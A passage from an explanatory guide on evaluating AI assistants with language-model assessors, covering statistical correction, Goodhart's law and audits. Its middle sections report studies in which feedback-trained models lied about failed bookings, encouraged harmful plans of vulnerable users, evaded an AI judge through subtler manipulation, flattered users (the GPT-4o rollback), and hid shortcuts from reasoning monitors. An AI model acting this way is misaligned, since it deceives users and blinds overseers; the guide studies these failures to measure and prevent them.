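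The two most precise estimates of the difference are both wrong. Rogan-Gladen is the least precise of the methods that give the right answer, because it uses the interviews only to estimate the assessor's error rates and ignores how many of the interviewed users benefited. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive general conditions under which prediction-powered methods have the smaller variance in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

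PPI++ was also the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests. In math, it estimated Gemma's lead at −0.9 points, close to the true value, which fell within its interval. In biology, it got the direction right but estimated a lead of 14.9 points (5.9 to 23.7) when the true lead was 4.8. Even the best correction may not give accurate estimates when the assessor can barely tell success from failure.

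### How many interviews an assessor saves

Even ± 7.4 points is too wide for most product decisions. To measure the difference between A and B to within 3 points, the company would need about 1,200 interviews per version with PPI++, no matter how many logs the assessor scored. Without the assessor, it would need about 2,050. The reduction is worthwhile, but the company would still need more than half of the interviews.

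With plenty of logs and the best value of λ, the share of interviews saved is the square of the correlation between the assessor's scores and the trusted labels. A correlation of 0.65, which GPT-4.1 achieved with customers' ratings of support chats, would save about 42%. The best program for predicting ratings of coding agents achieved only 0.29, which would save about 8%, so the company might as well spend its time on interviewing.

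The assessor also adds little if the company has few logs beyond those of the people it interviews, because it is useful for covering users who weren't interviewed.

### Why the interviewed users must be a random sample

Prediction-powered inference applies the average error among interviewed users to all users. It therefore assumes that the interviewed users resemble everyone else, which may not be true if they volunteered.

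Suppose 60% of version A's users benefited, and those who did are twice as likely to accept an interview. Interviews alone would then put the share at 75%. Prediction-powered inference gives 64.5%, which is closer but still too high. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 60%, because it needs only the error rates, and the difference in acceptance doesn't change them.

Lee and colleagues are right that Rogan-Gladen has this advantage, but it depends on the assessor reading volunteers' logs as accurately as other people's. Volunteers may write longer messages, thank the assistant more or report results more often, in which case the error rates from their logs won't apply to everyone.

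The assessor has scored everyone's logs, so the company can check for an unrepresentative sample by comparing the raw scores of interviewed users with those of the rest. In this example they would be 72.5% and 62%, so the company should follow up with the people who didn't reply. Similar raw scores wouldn't prove that the sample was representative, since people who decline may differ in ways their logs don't show.

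A random sample doesn't have to give everyone the same chance. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets researchers label some cases more often than others. They must know each case's chance of selection, and no chance can be zero. Every user then gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (trusted label − prediction) ÷ chance of being interviewed

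Users who weren't interviewed keep their predicted value, and interviewed users get a corrected one. Suppose a user has a 1 in 20 chance of being interviewed. The assessor predicts that she benefited (1), but the interview shows that she didn't (0). The prediction error is multiplied by 20, so her corrected value is 1 − 20 = −19. This is absurd as a description of her, but it makes sense in a total because she also represents 19 similar users who weren't interviewed. They each count as 1, so the 20 values add up to zero.

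The prediction can either be the assessor's verdict or come from a statistical model that combines the verdict with other facts, such as the user's language. The model used for each user must be trained only on other people's trusted labels. If everyone has the same chance of an interview and the prediction is the verdict alone, the method gives nearly the same total as prediction-powered inference.

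The company could use it to interview one in five users whose logs contain a complaint and one in 50 of the rest. The company would then learn more about harm without making harm look more common than it is. It could also interview more people from small groups, to correct comparisons between groups when the assessor's errors depend on who is speaking. But very small chances of being interviewed make the total less precise, because one surprising interview from the one-in-50 group would change it a lot.

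Corrections like this matter even when the assessor is accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, using 90% accurate labels without correction produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Across 18 real datasets, their method consistently had low bias, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. It didn't always have the smallest error, because a biased method can sometimes give a closer estimate.

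When people refuse interviews, however, the company no longer knows each user's real chance of ending up in the sample, because it can't control who accepts its invitations. This is a strong reason to invite fewer people and spend more on reminders and payment, since 200 interviews from 250 invitations are better evidence than 400 from 8,000.

### What the trusted labels have to be

All these methods correct the assessor toward the trusted labels, so any errors in those labels carry over into the corrected results. According to Ludwig and colleagues, a researcher first needs a way of measuring the construct that they would be happy to use on every case if they had the time and money. The researcher then applies it to a random sample, estimates how the model's errors vary with the things being compared, and subtracts the resulting bias. The company did this when it subtracted 2 points from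 version A's total and 8 from version B's.

The first condition is hardest to meet for a construct like "improved wellbeing," because a researcher who can't describe what evidence would show whether someone benefited has nothing to calibrate against. Ludwig and colleagues consider defining the construct as whatever a particular model outputs. That removes the error by definition, but the result then changes with every new model, and the model's output isn't what researchers set out to measure.

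When a study tests how well a model predicts an outcome, such as whether a user will cancel, Ludwig and colleagues also require that the model hasn't seen the test cases in training. Similarly, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the assessor is independent of the labeled data, so the calibration sample shouldn't include cases that the company used to improve its prompt.

When these conditions hold, the correction can work with few labels. Ludwig and colleagues tested it on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, used the human labels for only 250, and estimated how topics related to facts such as the sponsor's party. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased. The corrected ones were close to unbiased and, on average, more accurate than estimates from the 250 labels alone. Results were similar with 125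 labels. But a bill's topic is usually clear from its description. Benefit is probably harder to judge, so the correction may reduce the need for human labels by less.

### Methods that need fewer human labels

Trusted labels are expensive, and two technology companies have proposed ways to manage with few or none. Both replace labels with assumptions.

*From Stochasticity to Signal* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), a paper from Google, uses a language model to rate each customer service call several times. A Bayesian model then infers the customer's true satisfaction from the pattern of agreement between ratings. It also estimates the language model's error rates and the effect of a change in the service, all without human labels. In a simulation with 1,000 calls and five ratings each, it estimated a false positive rate of 0.159 when the true rate was 0.15, and an effect of −7.6 points when the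 true effect was −8.7.

The basic version assumes that each error rate is below 50% and that ratings of the same call are independent once the true answer is fixed. The second assumption is doubtful, because a language model can repeat the same mistake on every run. If the company's assessor gave the same verdict five times for every user, the method would estimate that the assessor hardly ever erred and that version B was about six points better. Zhang and Martinez offer an extension in which errors depend on how difficult the model finds each call, but a model can be wrong about a call it finds easy. They tested the basic version and the extension only on simulated data that matched their assumptions.

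Amazon's surrogate index, which produced the second of Zhao and colleagues' two conflicting estimates, does use human feedback, but only from the few people who vote thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It models how those votes relate to six AI-generated scores, such as whether an answer sticks to its sources, then uses the scores to predict how everyone else would vote.

Zhao and colleagues rely on three assumptions, which they argue for but don't test. The first is that an update affects votes only through the six scores. This would fail for version B, because none of the scores measures flattery. The second is that nothing else that affects votes differs between the old and new versions. The third is that the scores relate to satisfaction in the same way among people who vote and people who don't. This assumes away much of the problem the method is meant to solve, which is that voters are unusual.

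For one group of questions, the estimates from votes and from the surrogate index both indicated that satisfaction had fallen, but by very different amounts (−0.362 and −0.029). Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to bias in who votes, but the six scores could equally be missing most of what voters care about. A few hundred ratings from randomly chosen users would help determine which explanation is right.

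### How often the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion

Correcting a total doesn't help much if researchers can keep trying prompts until they like the answer. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

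The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and 50% with the smallest. The most common mistake was missing a real difference, and even when the models correctly found one, their estimate of its size was often wrong. The error rate was highest, close to 70%, for results near the usual threshold for statistical significance. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so careful prompt writing offers little protection.

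These were accidents, but someone who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing among the same models and prompts. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. When there was a real difference, they could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3%. A reader who saw only the chosen prompt could not tell that the answer had been selected this way.

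The models the study tested are now old, and error rates are probably lower with current ones. But the study found that even highly accurate models could produce wrong conclusions, and people using better models can still pick the most flattering of several results.

Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic about corrections than Ludwig and colleagues are. They found that as few as 100 human labels, used alone, kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and AI labels without correction. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method also controlled false positives, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

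Ludwig and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the truth, while Baumann and colleagues counted a result as wrong if it was not significant but the result from the full set of human labels was. With 200 interviews per version, the company's best interval is ± 7.4 points, so the company would usually miss a real improvement of five points. The correction is not at fault for these misses, because the raw scores would have produced "significant" differences more often only by leaving most of the uncertainty out of their intervals.

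### Settling the analysis in advance

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt before they start and report every combination they try. Ludwig and colleagues add that calibration also helps, because after correction every prompt gives an estimate of the same quantity. But a company that corrects ten prompts and reports the highest result is still favoring results that are high by chance, so it should decide the following before anyone sees a score.

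| Decision | The company's plan |
|---|---|
| Main result | Difference between B and A in the share of users who score a four or five on day 14 |
| Model and prompt | One fixed model version and one main prompt. The reworded prompts are checks, and the company reports them all |
| Logs with no result | "Not enough evidence" counts as a no, in the calibration sample and in the total |
| Interviews | 1,200 randomly chosen users per version, none of them used to write the prompt |
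| Correction | PPI++, with a separate calibration for each version |
| Rule for switching | Switch to B only if the whole 95% interval for the difference is above zero |

If the company has to change the plan, perhaps because the provider withdraws the model, it should report the change and rescore both versions with the replacement model.

Fiedler also recommends publishing the sensitivity, specificity and J for each version, with intervals, and explaining which sources of uncertainty the main interval covers. If the company had only 200 interviews per version, its report might read: "The assessor's raw scores were 62% for A and 68% for B. After separate calibration, both were 60%. The difference was 0 points, with a 95% interval from −7 to +7." Version B could still be five points better or worse than A, so this result doesn't show that the versions are equally good. The company would need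 more interviews to find out.

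## What happens when the score becomes a target

The company's plan covers one comparison between two versions. Suppose managers decide to judge every later change by the assessor's score. The product team soon has 100 variants of the assistant, each with slightly different instructions. Calibrating them at 1,200 interviews each would take 120,000 interviews, so the team scores the logs instead and releases the variant with the highest total.

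The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. This idea, known as Goodhart's law, is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How badly the measure fails depends on the kind of errors it contains and how hard people try to raise the score.

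### Choosing the highest score

Suppose each variant's score is its true benefit plus an error. The error is whatever the assessor still gets wrong about a variant after averaging thousands of logs, such as overrating its tone. Assume benefit and error are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread across variants. The average variant has a benefit of zero, and the unit is one standard deviation of benefit.

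The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Half of the variance in scores comes from benefit, so on average half of the winner's lead does too, and its expected benefit is about 1.8.

| Variants tried | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected benefit |
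|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Choosing by score is still worthwhile under these assumptions. This team gains 1.8 from its 100 variants, compared with the 2.5 it would gain if it could observe benefit directly. The team would be wrong to announce a gain of 3.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how much to adjust the scores, which here means halving them all. The company could calibrate a random dozen of the variants to find out how much to shrink its own scores.

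The result is much worse if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. A variant with a very high score is probably both good and overrated if errors are normal, but if they are heavy-tailed, it probably has one enormous error and its benefit could be anything. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the benefit and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected benefit of the options that reach the required score eventually falls back toward the average as that score rises.

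Choosing by score can fail badly if benefit is distributed as before but the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Half of all errors are still between −1 and +1, but the best of 100 variants typically scores about 46, and its expected benefit is only about 0.06. With 1,000 variants, the expected benefit falls to about 0.006. The team does barely better than choosing at random, and trying more variants lowers the winner's expected benefit.

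*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs.

An estimate of hours saved can be wrong by almost any amount, whereas a score from one to five can be off by at most four points. If the assessor credits one user in 1,000 with saving 5,000 hours, the average rises by five hours, even if the other 999 gained nothing. The company can prevent this by capping each user's estimate before averaging. Capping the average afterwards doesn't work as well, because the extreme values have already affected it.

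There is some evidence that learned scores have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and the scores looked roughly normal in most of their tests. If errors are light-tailed and independent of benefit, stronger selection keeps increasing the expected benefit. But they acknowledge that errors and benefit probably aren't independent in practice. If a variant raises its score by keeping bad news from users, its error rises as its benefit falls. The team could then choose a harmful variant even if scores are capped at five.

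### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. The table above shows regressional Goodhart, where selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. This happens with any imperfect measure, even if nobody does anything wrong.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those used to check the measure. A wind gauge can be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, a slightly warmer assistant might help more people because they stay until the task is done. But the warmest of 100 variants might agree with everything its users say, and a calibration based on ordinary variants wouldn't apply to it.

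In causal Goodhart, someone changes a thing that usually accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favor length, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Similarly, users in the company's logs sometimes come back to say thank you after getting a refund, but making more users say thank you won't get anyone a refund.

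Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. They also retell the story, possibly a legend, of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them. If the company paid its product team for each finished task, the team could have the assistant split one electricity dispute into three tasks: finding the tariff, writing the letter and sending it. The woman with the bill would then count as three successes without getting any money back. The rubric for versions A and B prevents this by scoring only the first task a user brings.

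### Training on users' approval

Training a model to score higher can lead it to exploit errors in the score that no existing variant exploits, while selection can only favor variants that already exploit such errors. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is an early study of what happens when a language model is optimized against a score for too long. It used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When language models were optimized against the smaller reward models, their scores from the large one rose at first and then fell. The study warned that its formulas for this pattern might stop working once models could actively manipulate their scores, which models in 2022 could not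 do.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed models learning something close to manipulation. The researchers took Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that was already safety-trained, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy-like chats, bookings, political questions, and advice about risky actions such as trying a drug.

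In the booking chats, the assistant's booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant admitted the error, so the assistant learned to falsely say that the booking had gone through. In the therapy chats, some simulated users wanted approval for things like returning to drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage them. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme.

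At first every simulated user rewarded answers that encouraged harmful plans, which is unrealistic for therapy. So Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible, giving them background details that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

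An average score can miss this. If 2% of version B's users are susceptible and every one of them is harmed, the share of users who benefit falls by at most two percentage points. The company planned 1,200 interviews per version to measure a difference to within three points, so this harm could fall within the margin of error. But about 24 of those interviews would be with susceptible users. If half of them scored a one on the rubric, version B would have 12 extra scores of one, which would stand out if version A had only one or two. The company should therefore count scores of one separately from the main result. This works only if users know they are worse off, and in Anthropic's study of real conversations, some users who had acted on false beliefs evidently didn't.

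Williams and colleagues also tried using an AI judge to keep harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking chats the model unexpectedly switched from lying about bookings to discouraging users from making them, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the judge to recognize as harmful. An assessor that reliably catches false claims about refunds could similarly train an assistant to talk people out of asking for refunds.

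Standard public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity weren't much help either, because the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Mixing safety data into the training improved the models' scores on these tests but did little to change how they behaved in the therapy chats.

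The study had no real users, and clues to real people's vulnerability are probably less obvious than a background note calling someone gullible. Williams and colleagues respond that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users reward harmful answers, which seems plausible. They also got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted harm that ordinary tests miss, but not how often this happens in real products.

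### The GPT-4o rollback

Five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update went out on April 25, 2025, and OpenAI started rolling it back three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

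The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI presented this as a likely explanation and didn't report an experiment that removed one change at a time. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

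OpenAI had tested the update before release, and its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their votes, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy to check this. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

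Versions A and B are in a very similar experiment. If the company's main outcome measure were satisfaction on the day of the session, an update like this one could pass with the whole confidence interval for its effect above zero.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good. It still considers votes a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can fail. The booking experiment suggests that thumbs-down votes are risky too, since users punished the assistant for telling the truth about an error.

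### Feedback with hindsight

When people rate answers too soon, one remedy is to show them the consequences first. *RLHS* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, describes a way to do this without waiting for the consequences to happen. Before rating an answer, evaluators see a simulation of what happens after the user acts on it. For the letter about the electricity bill, they would read the supplier's refusal and learn about the late fee, and would presumably rate the letter lower than the delighted user did.

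Models trained this way helped users more than models trained on immediate feedback, both in three kinds of advice task and in experiments with people. Users' satisfaction also stayed high, so the models could give more accurate advice without annoying people.

But the simulation's accuracy depends on the model that produces it. If that model has also learned the false rule that suppliers must cancel charges more than six months old, it will simulate a refund, and the evaluator will reward the false advice. *RLHS* also acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. A real interview on day 14 avoids both problems, but it makes training slower and provides far fewer ratings. The company could use simulated outcomes for most of its training and interviews to check whether the simulations are accurate.

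### Penalizing an admission

Training a model on a score that depends on what it discloses can teach it to disclose less. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

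Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

These last two figures are shares of the shortcuts, not of all tasks. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have reported a drop of about 10%.

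This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run at Google, the model's reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore a likely reason the model stopped mentioning shortcuts in the first run, and Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

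The company's assessor could create the same incentive by accident. Suppose the assistant tells the woman with the electricity bill, "I'm not certain this rule covers your contract." An assessor may give that log a lower score than one in which the assistant sounds sure. Training on the score could then make the logs look better by leaving the mistake about the rule and removing the warning that could have alerted readers to it. An interview after the supplier replies is harder to distort in this way, because the supplier refuses whether or not the assistant expressed doubt.

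### How teams and products raise scores

A team can raise its score without lying. If it chooses whom to interview, it can invite users who have just finished a task, or follow up less with those who stopped using the product. It can also send invitations on day 2, while people are still pleased with their letters, instead of day 14. Each choice is easy to defend on practical grounds, so the person who decides whom to invite shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the result.

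The product can change the evidence too. Suppose version B ends every session by asking "Did that help?" Many people will say yes and thank it out of politeness, so the logs will contain more thanks. Thanks don't count as evidence under the rubric, but the assessor may not apply the rubric perfectly.

Asking users a better question can raise a version's score without helping more of them. If version B asks a week later whether the refund has arrived, its logs will record more outcomes than version A's. Suppose each version helps 60 users in 100, and the logs show this for 30 of A's users and 40 of B's. Under the company's plan, "not enough evidence" counts as no benefit, so an assessor that reads every log correctly will report 30% for A and 40% for B. Calibrating each version separately against interviews corrects the gap. If the company thinks the follow-up question is useful, it should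 add the question to both versions.

Some text raises an AI judge's score even though the work is no better. Such text can appear without anyone intending it, because training or selection keeps whatever the judge rewards. If scores rise while refunds, corrections and complaints stay the same, the company has reason to suspect that the work hasn't improved.

Language models tend to rate answers from their own model family more favorably than they deserve, perhaps partly because text similar to their own is more predictable to them. If version A runs on one company's model and version B on another's, an assessor from B's family may slightly inflate every score for B. This differential error would probably grow if the company also trained B on those scores, because B would drift further toward the style that the assessor rates highly. Using an assessor from a third family is a sensible precaution,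 though models trained on similar text may share some biases.

### Measuring sycophancy, then training against it

Anthropic has measured a problem in logs, changed its model and measured again. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and a classifier identified roughly 38,000 of those as requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or what to do about a partner.

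A second classifier checked for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so by these figures they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

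Users also disagreed with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects (in 21% of conversations, compared with 15%). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9% of the rest. Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship conversations for training. Claude produced two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behavior.

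Anthropic tested the result on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It gave the new models the beginning of each conversation as if it were their own, then graded what they wrote next. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. On relationship guidance, the sycophancy rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was half that of Opus 4.6. The rate also fell across the other subjects.

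The final measure was only partly independent of the training. Claude graded the training answers, and another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, was the study's automated grader, so the two could make the same mistakes about what counts as sycophancy. If both missed a subtle kind of flattery, training could leave it unchanged or even increase it while the measured rate fell. Anthropic checked a small subset of the grades by hand, using conversations it had permission to read, which provides some protection against this.

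The choice of test conversations may also have favored the new model. For example, an old model and a new model might each be sycophantic in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, with only 50 of those 100 in common. If researchers test both on the 100 conversations where the old model failed, they will count 100 failures for the old model and 50 for the new one. The rate will appear to halve even though the models are equally sycophantic overall. This effect would be strongest if most of the original failures came from Opus 4.6 itself, and weaker if they came from other models.

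The halving also applies to this difficult test rather than to ordinary use, so it doesn't mean that the rate in relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. Many things changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

Still, the improvement is probably at least partly real. Anthropic trained on artificial conversations and tested on real ones, so the model couldn't have memorized the test. It also improved on subjects that the new training data didn't cover. A person can see the difference without a classifier in one of Anthropic's examples, where a user asked whether some texts were clingy and then objected to the answer. The older Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer back and forth, while Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described.

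Anthropic could make a stronger case by running both models on a new random sample of conversations and having people grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. That would still measure sycophancy rather than benefit, because a frank answer can be wrong, and the person who gets it may ignore it. Anthropic suggests interviewing people afterward to learn what they did with the guidance.

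### The case for optimizing the score anyway

A company that refuses to optimize a benefit score will probably optimize time spent, return visits or thumbs-up votes instead, because products compete for users. These targets may well be worse. An assistant that makes people send ten messages to fix its mistakes can look more engaging than one that gets the task right the first time, and votes can reward flattery, as happened with GPT-4o.

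The selection example gives a rough way to compare targets. If the target and the benefit are normally distributed, the expected benefit of the best-scoring of 100 variants is 2.5 times the correlation between the two. A score with as much error as benefit has a correlation of 0.71, which gives the 1.8 in the table. A target with a correlation of 0.3 would give about 0.8. If a measure of engagement had a correlation of −0.2, choosing the most engaging variant would leave users worse off than choosing at random, so even a fairly inaccurate assessor would be a better target. These correlations are invented, and the company would have to estimate its own.

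The strongest objection is that people tend to optimize harder for a better target. Few managers believe that a thumbs-up proves someone's life improved, but they might well believe a number labeled "benefit" and stop listening to testers who say that something feels off. A score that works well for choosing between ten variants can also fail after months of training, when the model produces answers unlike any that people checked.

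This justifies limiting how hard the company optimizes and keeping some measures out of training, but it doesn't justify going back to counting clicks. The company can use raw scores to reduce its 100 variants to five, then randomly assign users to them and interview 1,200 users of each. That takes 6,000 interviews instead of 120,000. The assessor's errors can still keep a good variant off the shortlist, but they can't decide the winner on their own, because the final choice depends on what happened to people two weeks later.

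## Auditing an assessor in use

The company checked and calibrated its assessor on versions A and B. It now uses the raw scores to shortlist variants that didn't exist then, for users who may differ from the original ones. To find out whether it can still trust the scores, it needs an audit with five parts:

1. People label a random sample of cases and compare their labels with the assessor's.
2. The auditors change one detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the score moves.
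3. They plant cases to which they already know the answer.
4. They repeat these checks when the assessor, the product or the users change.
5. They keep one measure of real outcomes away from the product team, and watch for the score rising while that measure doesn't.

### Reading a random sample

The assessor's false-positive rate is the share of people who didn't benefit whom it scores as having benefited (1 minus its specificity). If the auditors expect a rate of about 10% and want to know it to within 3 percentage points, they need

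1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 385 cases

All 385 must be people whom human readers judged not to have benefited, because only they can be false positives. If 40% of users don't benefit, the auditors have to label about 960 random cases to find 385. The 1,200 interviews per version in the company's original plan would include about 480 such people, so a full comparison already gives this estimate for each version. The labels should come from day-14 interviews where possible, since the log often ends too soon to show whether someone benefited.

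Auditors should sample separately from each score, user group, language and product version, so that they get enough of the rare cases. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a check on a language model that had put 10.3% of survey responses in one category. A random sample of 200 would have included only about 20 of them. The researchers therefore drew 100 responses at random and oversampled that category in the other 100. Two people coded all 200 without seeing the model's labels. The researchers also reported agreement on the random 100 alone, because choosing cases by the model's label can inflate agreement with it.

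Auditors can greatly overestimate the share of harmed users an assessor finds if they read a larger fraction of flagged cases than unflagged ones and don't correct for it. Suppose the assessor flags 100 of 1,000 users as harmed. It is right about 80 of them but misses 45 harmed users among the other 900, so it finds 80 of 125, or 64%. Auditors who read all 100 flagged cases and 100 of the unflagged ones would find 80 harmed users in the first group and 5 in the second, and might conclude that the assessor finds 80 of 85, or 94%. Each unflagged case they read represents nine users, so they should count those 5 as 45, which gives 64%.

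Finding 385 cases in every language would be too expensive. With 100 cases, the margin of error on a 10% error rate is about 6 percentage points, and with 35 it is about 10. With either sample, an auditor could discover that the assessor was wrong about, say, 40% of Telugu speakers who didn't benefit, but couldn't tell an error rate of 10% from one of 15%.

Breaking results down by group matters even when overall accuracy is good. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested a model on 12,100 English essays by speakers of 11 other languages. At every proficiency level, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. The company's auditors should likewise compare groups among users who received the same label from human raters, because otherwise they can't tell bias from a real difference in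 benefit.

The readers also need to understand the users. Ivey and colleagues examined the 40 interview excerpts on which their model and human raters disagreed most. In 19, interviewees used terms from their own culture or work without explaining them, such as "EPWs", the US Marines' term for enemy prisoners of war. In another 10, interviewees gave short answers like "mm-hmm", which the model tended to rate lower than the human raters did. A reader who doesn't know the jargon may make the same mistake as the model, and the audit will count their shared mistake as agreement.

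A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. METR (2026) checked 100 random messages that its software had classified as typed by a person rather than generated by an AI agent, and found no obvious mistakes. If the software had misclassified 3% of such messages, a sample of 100 would still have had about a 5% chance of containing no errors.

### Changing one thing that shouldn't matter

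A paired test compares the assessor's scores for two copies of the same log that differ in one detail. It needs no human labels, so the company can run it on hundreds of logs.

Scores also vary between runs on the same log, so the auditors need to rerun the unedited logs too. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses this design on language models that stand in for survey respondents. The researchers changed only a person's gender, job role or education, then compared the shift in answers with the variation between repeat runs. If the company's assessor gives scores with a variance of 0.5 across reruns, 500 pairs are enough to measure an average shift to within about 0.09 points.

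Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If an edit raises 50 scores by two points and lowers another 50 by two, the average shift is zero. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) therefore reports the average size of the shifts regardless of direction, and the share of pairs that shift by more than two points. The company counts a benefit starting at a score of four, so it should also report how many users' scores cross that threshold.

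*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats a user's thanks as a sign of satisfaction with the previous answer, and reports that manual reviews matched a model's ratings in over 87% of cases. But if the reviewers and the model both rely on thanks, they will agree even when people are only being polite. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), simulated users end their conversations with a scripted "Thanks a lot!", so the researchers told their AI judges not to treat this as satisfaction. The company's rubric has a similar instruction. Deleting the thanks from 500 logs and scoring them again would show whether the assessor follows it.

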